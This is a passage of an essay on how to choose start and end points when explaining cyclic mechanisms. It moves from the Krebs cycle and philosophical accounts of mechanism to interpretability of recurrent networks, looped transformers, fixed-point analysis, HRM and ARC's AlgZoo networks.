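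Control is also hard to describe as a step in a sequence. The arms of James Watt's steam engine governor swing outwards as the flywheel speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. When the wheel slows, the arms drop and the supply increases. Speed and steam supply affect each other the whole time the engine is running. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's own definition of a mechanism allows for this, since it refers to parts, operations, organisation and their "orchestrated functioning" but does not mention a start or a finish.

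That definition only postpones the choice of end points until someone describes the mechanism, since even a simulation has to start somewhere. Bechtel's examples show that describing a cycle as a sequence can leave out what matters most about it, but not that every description with a start and a finish must do so. The Krebs cycle shows what such a description gets right and wrong.

### One turn of the Krebs cycle, cut in two places

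Biochemists discovered this cycle because they couldn't finish a line. In 1920 Torsten Thunberg was trying to work out how cells break down food, and he arranged several acids known from cell extracts in a plausible order:

succinic → fumaric → malic → oxaloacetic → pyruvic → acetic

Each reaction in his scheme was of a familiar type, but he could not continue past acetic acid, because removing two more hydrogen atoms would not give any known compound. He proposed that two molecules of acetic acid each lose one hydrogen atom and join to form succinic acid. This closed the line into a ring, though the details were wrong. In 1937 Hans Krebs and William Johnson proposed that oxaloacetic acid left over from the previous turn combines with a compound derived from pyruvic acid to form citric acid. After the discovery of coenzyme A in the 1940s, biochemists recognised that the compound was acetyl-CoA,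 which carries a two-carbon fragment.

In outline, one turn now looks like this:

1. Acetyl-CoA passes its two carbon atoms to oxaloacetic acid, which has four, and this makes citric acid, which has six.
2. A series of reactions removes two carbon atoms as carbon dioxide and leaves succinic acid, which has four.
3. Succinic acid becomes fumaric acid, then malic acid, then oxaloacetic acid again.

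This description starts and ends the cycle at oxaloacetic acid. We could just as well follow Thunberg's order and start with succinic acid. Both descriptions need the enzymes in the set-up, but they differ in other ways.

| | Cut at oxaloacetic acid | Cut at succinic acid |
|---|---|---|
| Acid in the set-up | Oxaloacetic | Succinic |
| Acetyl-CoA must be available by | The first step | The fourth step |
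| Carbon dioxide leaves | Before the last three steps | After the first four steps |
| Acid present at the end | Oxaloacetic | Succinic |
| Net change | One acetyl group used, two molecules of carbon dioxide released | The same |

The net change, the order of the acids around the ring and the direction are the same wherever we cut the cycle. Krebs pointed out that the route from citric to succinic acid passes through different compounds from the route from succinic to citric, so the cycle is not a reversible reaction going back and forth. Both descriptions also require one of the acids to be there already, and both give it back at the end. But the cut alone determines which acid we call the starting material and whether acetyl-CoA comes in at the beginning or in the middle.

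These differences can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose a poison blocks the step from succinic to fumaric acid. If we cut the cycle at oxaloacetic acid, a single turn uses an acetyl group and releases both molecules of carbon dioxide before it gets stuck, so we might conclude that the blocked step isn't needed for breaking down the fuel. If we cut at succinic acid, the turn gets stuck before any acetyl-CoA enters, and we would conclude that the step is essential. The poison affects the cell in the same way wherever we cut, and over many turns the disagreement disappears. The cell goes on breaking down fuel until it has used up its remaining fumaric, malic and oxaloacetic acid, then stops unless it can get more of them from elsewhere.

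We also can't learn how fast the cycle runs from a description of one turn. Acetyl-CoA can enter only if there is oxaloacetic acid for it to combine with, which Bechtel mentions as one way cycles regulate themselves. The first cut puts oxaloacetic acid in the set-up, so we take for granted something that can limit the rate. Another control involves pyruvate kinase, the enzyme for the last reaction of glycolysis (the pathway that breaks down glucose before the cycle begins). When the cell makes more acetyl-CoA than the cycle can use, the surplus builds up and inhibits this enzyme, so the supply of new acetyl-CoA falls. We wouldn't see this with either cut, because the surplus builds up over many turns and the enzyme isn't part of the cycle.

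The supply of the acids themselves is another open question. Cells take some of them out of the cycle to build other molecules. Let $N_0$ be the number of acid molecules in the cycle at the start, and suppose the cell removes $d$ of them and adds $r$ new ones during each turn. After $k$ turns the number is

$$N_k = N_0 + k(r - d).$$

If the cycle started with 1,000 molecules of the acid and lost 10 per turn with none added, it would be empty after 100 turns. The first turn would restore 99 per cent of the acid, so a description of that turn alone would look almost perfect. An explanation of how the cycle keeps going has to include where the replacement molecules come from.

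### When the end points decide the parts list

The choice of end points matters even more on Craver and colleagues' 2021 account, where it determines which parts belong to the mechanism. They represent a phenomenon as a process with an input and an output, and they define its components as whatever lies on the causal path or paths between the two. Their main example is a worm that backs away when someone touches its head. The touch is the input and the backward movement is the output, so both lie outside the mechanism. The neurons and muscles that connect them are its components. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had earlier developed a related idea, on which many of the relations between a mechanism and its parts are causal.

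Craver and colleagues answer part of Bechtel's objection by arguing that we can and should understand feedback and cycles as sequences in time. The same component may appear at several stages, as the heart does in the circulation of the blood. The oxaloacetic acid at the start of a turn of the cycle is then a different stage from the oxaloacetic acid at the end, so nothing has to cause itself. Unrolling a recurrent network separates its stages in much the same way. This resolves the puzzle about causation, but it leaves open where along the sequence to put the input and the output.

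In the Krebs cycle, the choice of start and end points changes which parts count as components. If the input is the entry of one acetyl group and the output is the release of two molecules of carbon dioxide in the same turn, the enzymes that turn succinic acid back into oxaloacetic acid aren't components, because they act after the output. If the output is instead the carbon dioxide that the cell releases over the next hour, those enzymes are components, because they act between the input and most of the output. Even if we always describe one full turn, oxaloacetic acid is outside the mechanism when the turn starts and ends there, but inside it when the turn starts and ends at succinic acid.

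Craver and colleagues could reply that this is how it should be. They define every mechanism relative to what it does, and releasing carbon dioxide once is a different phenomenon from releasing it for an hour. This reply is good when the phenomenon determines the end points, but not when an investigator has chosen them for convenience, as Darden allows, because then convenience also determines the parts list.

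Baumgartner and Casini, writing in the philosophy journal *Ergo* in 2025, raise a more basic objection, which is that "causally between" has no clear meaning. Craver and colleagues offer a set of experiments that, taken together, are meant to show that a part is a component:

- Start the input while inhibiting the part, and the output changes or fails to appear.
- Stimulate the part directly, and the output appears.
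- Start the input and let the process run, and the part becomes active as well as the output.

The part's activity also has to be of the same kind, and within overlapping ranges, in the different experiments.

"Between" may mean only that the part lies somewhere on a path of causes from input to output. Baumgartner and Casini point out that two of the experiments would then be enough, and the matching requirement would have no purpose. If it means instead that influence must be able to travel from the input through the part to the output, the experiments aren't enough. Baumgartner and Casini show this with a system in which the part responds to the input only under one background condition and affects the output only under two others. If each experiment happens to take place under a suitable condition, the part passes them all, yet no influence ever gets through it. This seems a particular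 danger in cycles, where background conditions change from one phase to the next. Someone who tests a clock gene at one time of day and its protein at another could make this mistake.

Baumgartner and Casini's remaining criticism concerns stable structures. Craver and colleagues want to count the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals, as a component in the mechanism that turns pedalling into motion. But pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so the bracket isn't causally between pedalling and motion. An exception for conditions that influence the output without responding to the input would also make gravity and air temperature components. Accepting only parts of the bicycle would exclude them, but Baumgartner and Casini argue that the 2021 account can't do this because it deliberately stopped tying phenomena to whole objects.

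The experiments also can't rule out that a part is a component. Removing one kidney may not affect the regulation of the blood because the other compensates, so a part can fail the first test and still belong to the mechanism.

The criticism about stable structures is the most serious for neural networks. A trained network's weights are like the bracket in that no input changes them, but nobody would want to leave them out of the mechanism. It seems best to use "causally between" as a guide to which activities belong to a mechanism once someone has fixed the end points, and to list the stable structures separately in the set-up. The choice of end points would still need to be justified.

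### What a defensible cut requires

None of these philosophers gives a rule for where to cut a cycle. The cases above suggest one, although it is not an established principle. An investigator can cut wherever is convenient, provided the account states the phenomenon first, includes everything that carries over from before the cut, and draws no conclusion about the cycle that depends on where the cut is.

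An investigator has to specify the phenomenon first because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relevance to the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. Researchers sometimes have to revise their description of the phenomenon. Early work on metabolism treated heat as its product. After Karl Lohmann discovered ATP in 1929, biologists came to think that the point of metabolism was to store the energy of food in a chemical that other processes can use. The reactions were the same, but their end point changed because biologists had learned more about what they were for. For the Krebs cycle, the investigator needs to say at least whether the account covers one turn or sustained operation.

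It is easy to leave something out of the carried state. One test is whether two runs that agree on everything listed at the cut, and receive the same inputs afterwards, can still go on differently because of what happened earlier. If they can, the list is incomplete. (If the process involves chance, the test compares the probabilities of what happens next.) A neuron's resting voltage fails this test, although the standard account treats an action potential as over when the membrane returns to rest, so that a description of the next one can start from there. Levy and Bechtel report that a single action potential can affect the neuron's readiness to fire for up to minutes afterwards, and Shimon Marom concludes that action potentials have no characteristic timescale. Two neurons at the same voltage may therefore respond differently to the same stimulus.

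Researchers usually ignore these long after-effects, and Levy and Bechtel accept that drawing boundaries takes pragmatic judgement. The resulting accounts are approximate, and researchers widen the boundaries when the errors begin to matter. This is reasonable as long as researchers state what they have left out. They can probably leave out the after-effects when explaining a single pulse, but they need to include them when explaining how a neuron fires over several minutes.

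The best way to check the conclusions is to cut the cycle at a different point, describe it again, and see whether they still hold. The order of the acids still holds, as does the claim that each turn uses one acetyl group. The claim that the cell can break down fuel without the step from succinic to fumaric acid fails, as the two descriptions of the poisoned cell showed. Goldbeter's rhythm passes a similar check, because it returns after a disturbance.

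Sometimes the phenomenon itself has a starting point. If a biochemist adds succinic acid to a cell extract and measures what forms over the next minute, a description of the experiment should start with succinic acid, because the measurement starts when the acid is added. Which compound forms first then depends on the extract.

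## Fixing start and end points in recurrent and looped networks

A recurrent network, like the experiment with the cell extract, has a natural starting point because its hidden state is set before the first input arrives, usually to zero. Researchers don't have to choose a first step, as they do for the Krebs cycle. But the update rule doesn't determine where the run ends. It applies the same arithmetic at step 5 and step 5,000, so researchers have to decide which state counts as the result. They can write out a fixed number of steps, explain a single step and show that the rest follow from it, wait for the state to stop changing, or train a stopping rule. With a language model, they can also end the account each time the model produces a token.

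### A chain of fixed length

Unrolling turns the loop into a chain. Three steps of the running-total network become one formula in which every state has its own place:

$$h(3) = f\big(f(f(x_1) + x_2) + x_3\big)$$

This is a feed-forward network, one without loops, and it performs exactly the same computation as the recurrent network on runs of three steps. Researchers can look for circuits in it and patch its activations with their usual tools. If the task has a fixed length, as it does for ARC's tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a short list, the explanation covers every run the task requires.

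The chain becomes unmanageable for longer runs. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), which is about proving what a network can and can't output, shows that unrolling a network with $n$ memory units for $t$ steps adds $(t-1)n$ nodes. For 100 units and 50 steps, that is 4,900 extra nodes, and the difficulty of the proof grows exponentially with the size of the network. A proof about 50 steps also doesn't establish what the network can output at step 51.

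Unrolling can also hide where one repetition ends and the next begins. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) unrolled two looped language models, which are transformers that send their activations through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. One of them, Ouro-2.6B, uses a block of 48 layers four times, which unrolls into a chain of 192. To read the concepts the model represents partway through, they used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects a later layer, averaged over many texts. When they measured effects at the end of the whole chain, they read punctuation throughout the first three loops. When they measured effects at the end of each loop instead, they found meaningful content from the second loop onwards.

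One of their prompts was a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. They could read "Italy" in both the second and third loops, but the linear map from one to the other lost it. They attribute this to Ouro's training, which pushes the state at the end of every loop into a form that decodes directly into a token, so the next loop has to encode the content again. The boundaries between loops are therefore part of how Ouro works, and describing it as a plain chain of 192 layers leaves them out.

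In the other model, Huginn, the maps that Wang and Reid fitted at matching places in different repetitions were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991). Anyone who treated the chain as separate layers would have to explain the same thing sixteen times.

### One step, and the rest by induction

Because the weights are the same at every step, we can explain a single step, but we also need an argument by induction to cover a whole run. We choose a claim about the hidden state and check that it is true at the start. Then we show that if it is true before a step, it is also true afterwards, whatever the input. It follows that the claim is true at every step, however long the run.

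For the running-total network, we can claim that the state equals the largest total of any unbroken stretch of inputs ending with the latest one, counting an empty stretch as zero. Before any input arrives, the only stretch is the empty one and the state is 0. When a new input $x$ arrives, the best stretch is either empty or the previous best stretch followed by $x$. Its total is either 0 or the old state plus $x$, whichever is larger, which is exactly what the network computes. After 2, −5, 3, the possible totals are 0, 3, −2 and 0, and the state is 3. The claim isn't obvious from the update rule, and unrolling the network for any number of steps wouldn't prove it for every length. The proof depends on the starting state, because if $h(0)$ is 10, the claim is false before the first input.

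*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* replaces unrolling with a search for claims of this kind, called invariants. Finding an invariant that is both true and informative is hard. It is easiest when the network has learned a step that mathematicians already understand. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer that learns exactly the update of the power method, a textbook procedure for finding the main direction of variation in data. Mathematicians have already proved what happens when that update is repeated, so explaining one step is enough to explain the whole run.

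Most training doesn't push a network to do one step of the task per iteration. Requiring the final answer at every iteration rewards shortcuts that fail on longer problems. *PAR* (2026) instead trains iteration $k$ to hold the answer after $k$ steps of the task. When tracking rearrangements of five objects, networks trained this way on at most 16 steps stayed almost perfectly accurate at 256 steps, while the accuracy of networks trained by earlier methods collapsed. This is good evidence that the networks trained this way had learned a repeatable step, although it doesn't show how their weights carry it out.

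### A network that plans in Sokoban

A recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which you push boxes onto targets, shows how much a one-step account can explain in a more complicated network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered it from its weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Before each move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through its three recurrent layers. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. Many of these are "path channels", which hold the plan. A high number on a square in a path channel means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction.

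At each tick, small tables of weights extend the planned paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers in the path channels, and the same weights spread these numbers back along a path, which erases it. Where two plans conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The weights are the same at every tick, so this description covers any number of ticks, but it doesn't guarantee that the network can sustain a long path. The network was trained on 10 by 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, which suggests that the original weights were too weak to sustain paths that long.

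An account of this network could end at a tick, at a move or at the end of the level. If it covers a single move, it takes most of the plan as given, so it explains how the network reads its plan but little about where the plan came from. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much the carried state matters by replacing the stored values of chosen channels with values recomputed from the previous observation alone. When they did this to all 59 path channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did this to the other 37 channels, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. They couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, so the account still has gaps.

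### When one step is right 99 times in 100

Suppose a network tracks parity, meaning whether it has seen an odd or an even number of 1s so far. Our account of a single step is 99% accurate at predicting whether the network flips its answer, and its errors are independent. We start from the correct parity and use the account to predict the whole run, without correcting it along the way.

Let $p_n$ be the probability that the account has the right parity after $n$ steps. It will be right after the next step if it was right before and gets the step right, or if it was wrong before and makes another error, since two errors cancel:

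$$p_{n+1} = 0.99\,p_n + 0.01\,(1 - p_n) = 0.01 + 0.98\,p_n$$

The distance from one half therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.98 at each step. With $p_0 = 1$, this gives

$$p_n = \frac{1 + 0.98^n}{2}.$$

| Steps | Probability that the account has the right parity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 34 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |

After 100 steps, the account is only slightly more accurate than chance. To be right 90% of the time at that point, it would need to get about 99.89% of single steps right. We would miss this drop in accuracy if we tested the account one step at a time and gave it the network's true state before each step, because it would score 99% however long the run was.

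An accuracy of 99% per step doesn't determine how often the final parity is right unless we assume that errors are independent. An account that makes exactly one error in every run of 100 steps always ends with the wrong parity. The accuracy per step is the same if the account makes no errors in 99% of runs and gets every step wrong in the rest, but then the final parity is always right, because 100 errors cancel. So a one-step score should come with a description of when the errors occur or, better, a test on whole runs.

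Some recurrent networks can correct errors in their hidden state, but *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves that a large class of them, affine networks, can't. An affine network computes its next state by multiplying the old state by a matrix and adding a constant, both of which depend on the input. For example, suppose a network tracks parity, with +1 for even and −1 for odd. When a pair of inputs leaves parity unchanged, the network has to map both +1 and −1 to themselves. The only rule of the form $ah + b$ that does so has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so a state that has drifted to 0.9 stays at 0.9, and small errors in the same direction add up. A network with a nonlinear function such as tanh can have a slope below 1 around both points, which pulls a drifting state back towards them.

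Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. Their two kinds of non-affine network were still at least 90% accurate at 1,000 inputs on parity and on two harder tasks. Most affine networks failed earlier on at least some tasks, although several lasted to 1,000 on parity. Slight errors in an account's values for the hidden state may therefore be harmless in one network but make the account fail after 200 steps in another. If the account gets the parity itself wrong, neither kind of network will correct the error, because odd and even are both valid states.

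### States that stop moving

An account can also end where the state comes to rest. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the update rule, written $F$ here, maps to itself while the input $x$ stays constant, so $F(h^*, x) = h^*$. To see what happens near it, we start a small distance $\delta$ away and keep only the linear part of the rule:

$$F(h^* + \delta,\, x) \approx h^* + J\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta(t) \approx J^t\,\delta(0)$$

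$J$ is the Jacobian, a table showing how much each number in the next state changes when we slightly change each number in the current one. For the recurrent networks in *AlgZoo*, it is $W$ with each row multiplied by the slope of $f$ for that unit. The eigenvalues of $J$ are the factors by which displacements from the fixed point in certain directions grow or shrink at each step. A factor of 0.5 halves the displacement, a factor of 1.2 increases it by 20%, and a pair of complex factors makes the state spiral. If every factor is smaller than 1 in size, the fixed point attracts all nearby states, so we can explain where the run ends without knowing exactly where it began.

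Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a method for explaining trained networks. Theirs changed continuously, with $F(x)$ as the velocity of the state $x$, and they looked for fixed points by minimising

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2,$$

which is zero exactly where the state stands still. If you simply run a network forwards, you find only the states that attract. By minimising $q$ you can also find saddles, which attract from most directions and repel along a few, and slow points, where the state moves so little that the linear description is still useful.

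Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that remembers three bits. A brief pulse sets one of the bits to +1 or −1, and the network has to hold it until the next pulse. From 600 starting states they found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen are saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two have four unstable directions and no obvious use. When they gradually increased the strength of a pulse, the state came closer to a saddle and eventually crossed into the other memory. So the fixed points explain both where the network rests and how it moves from one memory to another.

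A network whose state never stops changing may settle into a limit cycle, as Goldbeter's model of the fly's clock does. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies. For each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the path that the state follows. The network never visits this point, but it was the best place to read off the rhythm, because the unstable eigenvalues there closely matched the frequency of the wave.

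*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports that networks trained to judge reviews had approximate fixed points along a line, which suits a network that has to keep a tally. The running-total network is the simplest example. When the input is zero, every positive state stays where it is and $J$ is exactly 1, so an error in the total persists unchanged, just as the total does. The theorem that usually justifies linearisation does not cover this case. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains that the theorem applies near hyperbolic fixed points, which have no eigenvalue of size exactly 1.

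The method also assumes a constant input. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) treats finding the fixed points as a first step, after which researchers must still work out how a changing input affects the network's dynamics. The search can also miss fixed points. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024), an exact method found all 17 fixed points of one network, while an approximate method generally missed some with the same amount of computation.

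### Whether looped language models settle

Looped language models suit fixed-point analysis better, because the prompt stays the same while the block repeats. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models on 256 school mathematics problems and compared the state after each loop with the state after 128 loops. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to loop settled quickly, but the state of Ouro-1.4B kept drifting.

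When a model has settled, its activations still change from layer to layer within the block, but each layer is at its own fixed point, so the same sequence of states repeats on every pass. Blayney and colleagues prove that if the state is fixed at one point in the block, it is fixed at every point, so whether a model has settled does not depend on where we choose to start and end the loop.

A few tokens behaved differently. About 0.02% of Huginn's tokens went round an orbit or slid steadily in one direction. With a long prompt that gave the model a persona, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.81% of the problems contained at least one such token. (Blayney and colleagues tuned their detector by eye, so these figures are rough.)

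They also trained small models in which a single number, $\rho$, sets how much of the old state carries over directly from one loop to the next. They trained with at most 16 loops. The layers kept behaving the same way well past 16 loops with $\rho = 0.25$, but with $\rho = 1$ the state kept growing and the predictions got worse past the trained depth.

Even if the state settles, we can't tell from that when the model reached its answer. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, measured both settling and reaching an answer in eight models. They counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones, and as decided once the model's top choice stopped changing.

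| Model | Re-reads the prompt at every loop | Tokens that settle | Tokens decided after one loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Yes | 98–100% | 33% |
| Parcae, Rec-OLMo | Yes | 98–100% | 76–89% |
| Ouro-2.6B | No | 93–96% | 76–89% |
| Ouro-1.4B | No | 10–19% | 76–89% |

Ouro-1.4B's predicted token is usually fixed in the first loop, although its state keeps changing in later loops. Huginn's state reliably settles, but its predicted token often changes while the state is settling. For most of Ouro's tokens, an explanation of why the model produced the token could stop after one loop, but an explanation of how its state evolves would also have to cover later loops.

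Blayney and colleagues saw drift in the smaller version of Ouro, which doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for Ouro-2.6B. The tests also differed, since Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for only six loops and checked whether its steps got smaller, not whether they stopped. Ouro was trained with four loops, and the two extra loops made it worse at predicting the next token of a prompt, with accuracy falling from 0.605 to 0.580 for the 1.4B model. It makes sense to end an account of Ouro at the fourth loop because of how it was trained.

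Even when a model settles, its tokens may not all settle at the same time. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that tokens in Huginn settle after different numbers of loops, and that a later token can settle before an earlier one. We also can't rely on the architecture to identify the end point. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) found that a fixed point can disappear in some networks and give way to an oscillation in others, even when the networks have the same design.

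### Resting on a wrong answer

Some designers now define the end of a run as the point where the model's state converges. The models in *Solve the Loop* (2026) refine their state until it barely changes, then produce an output. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that only a fixed point lets us trust a model to run for any number of loops without its answer getting worse. It also requires the fixed point to be correct, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is an example of why this matters.

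In 2025, the Singapore laboratory Sapient published HRM, a network with 27 million parameters for solving puzzles. A fast module updates at every step, while a slow module keeps the same state for a whole cycle. An outer loop then feeds the result back in to refine it further. HRM's designers justified their training method by assuming that once the network finds the solution, its state stops changing.

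In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tested this assumption on Sudoku. When HRM solved a hard puzzle of the kind it had trained on, it kept the solution. On very easy puzzles, with only a row or a single cell missing, it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. Ren and Liu fixed this by adding easier versions of the puzzles to the training data, which also raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

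On hard puzzles, some runs found the solution almost immediately. Others stayed near a wrong answer before suddenly jumping to the right one, wandered without finding anything, or settled on a wrong answer. For a single puzzle, the error typically stays on a plateau and then drops to zero or doesn't drop at all. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from one pass to the next, as if the loop gradually refined the answer, so an account of the average would be wrong about nearly every hard puzzle. Ren and Liu eventually reached 96.9% by combining the easier training puzzles with votes over relabelled copies of each puzzle and over several saved versions of the network, which gave HRM more chances to avoid settling on a wrong answer.

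A network can also take much longer to settle into a resting state than to find the answer. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, linearised HRM and another puzzle solver around their solutions and found oscillations that die away slowly and slow everything coupled to them. If an oscillation shrinks by a factor $r$ at each step, it takes about $\log(1/\delta)/(-\log r)$ steps to fall to a fraction $\delta$ of its original size. To fall to a hundredth, it needs 44 steps when $r = 0.9$ and 458 when $r = 0.99$. When Park and Rusch removed the oscillation near the solution, the state settled sooner and the answer stayed the same. But when they suppressed a similar oscillation in the other puzzle solver before its output had stabilised, performance got worse. A linear account of the end of the run therefore can't replace an account of how the network got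 there.

### Learned stopping rules

Some looped models have a trained gate that decides when to stop. After each loop $t$, the gate gives a probability $e_t$ of stopping there, provided the model hasn't already stopped. The overall probability of stopping at loop $t$ is then

$$q_t = e_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - e_j),$$

with whatever remains assigned to the last loop. This gives every input its own end point, and the researcher doesn't have to choose one. The gate does become part of the mechanism, though, and needs explaining too.

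Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, point out that the gate also shapes the states it later chooses between, because during training $q_t$ usually determines how much the error at each loop counts. They trained small models on arithmetic problems, and in some of them they used fixed weights for each loop's error instead of a gate. Simple stopping rules added after training, such as stopping once the model is confident enough, often did as well as a trained gate or better. In Ouro, the built-in gate was competitive but not always the best. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) observes that in those results the preferred rule depends on how much computation is allowed.

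A trained gate can also fire after the model has reached its decision. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's gate fires 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the model's top choice stops changing. In another model, LoopUS, the delay is 16.6 loops.

For HRM, the stopping rule matters less than the loop it controls. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports tests on a set of visual puzzles. (ARC Prize is not connected with the Alignment Research Center.) One refinement raised the score by 13 percentage points compared with none, while using the learned stopping rule instead of always running 16 loops changed it by only a few points. A model trained with up to 16 loops but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one, although neither refined its answer during the test. Much of the loop's benefit therefore comes from its effect on the weights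 during training, which an account of what the loop does at run time cannot explain.

### One token at a time

An ordinary transformer has no internal loop, but generating text creates one, because each token the model produces is added to the input for the next. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes written reasoning, or chain of thought, as feedback of this kind. The tokens can store intermediate results for later passes, although those passes may not use them.

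The obvious place to cut this loop is between tokens. The carried state is then the text, which anyone can read. The text also passes the test for carried state, because two runs with the same text so far have the same probabilities for everything that follows. Many interpretability tools use this cut. For example, circuit tracing produces a graph of the features that contribute to one next-token prediction for one prompt (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, 2026).

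The drawback is that everything the model has already written becomes part of the set-up. Suppose it makes a mistake early in a calculation and copies the wrong number into its final answer. An account of the last token would correctly describe the copying but omit the mistake. To find such influences, *Thought Anchors* (2025) treats the sentence as the unit and repeatedly regenerates the reasoning from the start of each sentence to find out which ones affect the rest.

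One could also explain each token in turn, but then errors accumulate much as they do for parity. If an explanation predicts each token correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 tokens exactly. Requiring an exact match is stricter than the parity test, because two errors don't cancel. It may be stricter than necessary, since a model can often reach the same answer in different words.

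## Three small recurrent networks, from fully to partly explained

Each recurrent network in *AlgZoo* reads a list of fixed length and gives its answer after the last number, so there is no question about end points. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the networks in January 2026, and its researchers have spent the most time on a family that learned to find the position of the second-largest number. For the list 2, 5, 3, 1, the right answer is the third position.

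A network in this family has $d$ hidden units and reads $n$ numbers, $x_0$ to $x_{n-1}$, one at a time. As before, the update rule is $h(t+1) = f(W\,h(t) + U\,x_t)$, where $f$ replaces negative values with zero and the hidden state starts at zero. The output, $V\,h(n)$, contains a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. $U$ contains $d$ weights, $W$ contains $d^2$ and $V$ contains $nd$, so a network with two hidden units and two inputs has 10 parameters. ARC's researchers have written up three of these networks.

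| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Do ARC's researchers understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Only partly |

These accuracies are for lists of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. The phenomenon is high accuracy on such lists.

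### Two standards for an explanation

ARC's researchers treat an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, a figure deduced from the weights rather than from trial runs. One of them, Winer, admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This also applies to parts of a network. For example, if two neurons were correlated on 100 samples, the rule doesn't allow the conclusion that they are correlated in general.

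A mechanistic estimate can still be very poor. For example, if a network has to pick one of ten positions, we might estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Suppose we run the 432-parameter network on $N$ random lists and report the share it gets right. The expected squared error is

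$$\frac{0.953 \times 0.047}{N} \approx \frac{0.045}{N},$$

so the typical error is 21 percentage points after one run and 0.2 points after 10,000. The guess of 10% is wrong by 85 points, which is much worse than a single run. A method might also get one network right by luck, so it has to match sampling on average over many networks. ARC's researchers get these by training from different random starts or, more cheaply, by adding noise to the weights of one network.

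ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe this advice as the history of how training or some other process selected the weights. Their intuition is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. They acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. If it is true, we could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play.

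The other way is surprise accounting, which ARC uses to decide whether a network is fully understood. We add up, in bits, how surprising each fact we had to check for the explanation is. A fact that was equally likely to be true or false adds one bit, and a match to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11. Then we add any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation. We fully understand the network if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. Roughly, if only one in $2^{40}$ settings of the weights would perform as well, training supplied 40 bits. An explanation that adds up to more than this contains coincidences that training doesn't account for.

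### Six regions in the smallest network

The 10-parameter network is small enough for us to follow every possible input. We first rescale the hidden units so that the weights in $U$ become +1 and −1, which doesn't change the output. The trained weights then have this form:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} +1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} -a & c \\ b & -d \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} + & - \\ - & + \end{pmatrix}$$

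Here $a$ and $d$ are positive and at most 1, $b$ and $c$ are at least 1, and for $V$ only the signs matter.

Let $\Delta$ be the second position's score minus the first's. It should be positive when $x_0$ is larger, because $x_1$ is then the second largest, and negative when $x_1$ is larger. Given the signs in $V$, $\Delta = -p\,h_1 + q\,h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the final values of the two hidden units and $p$ and $q$ are positive.

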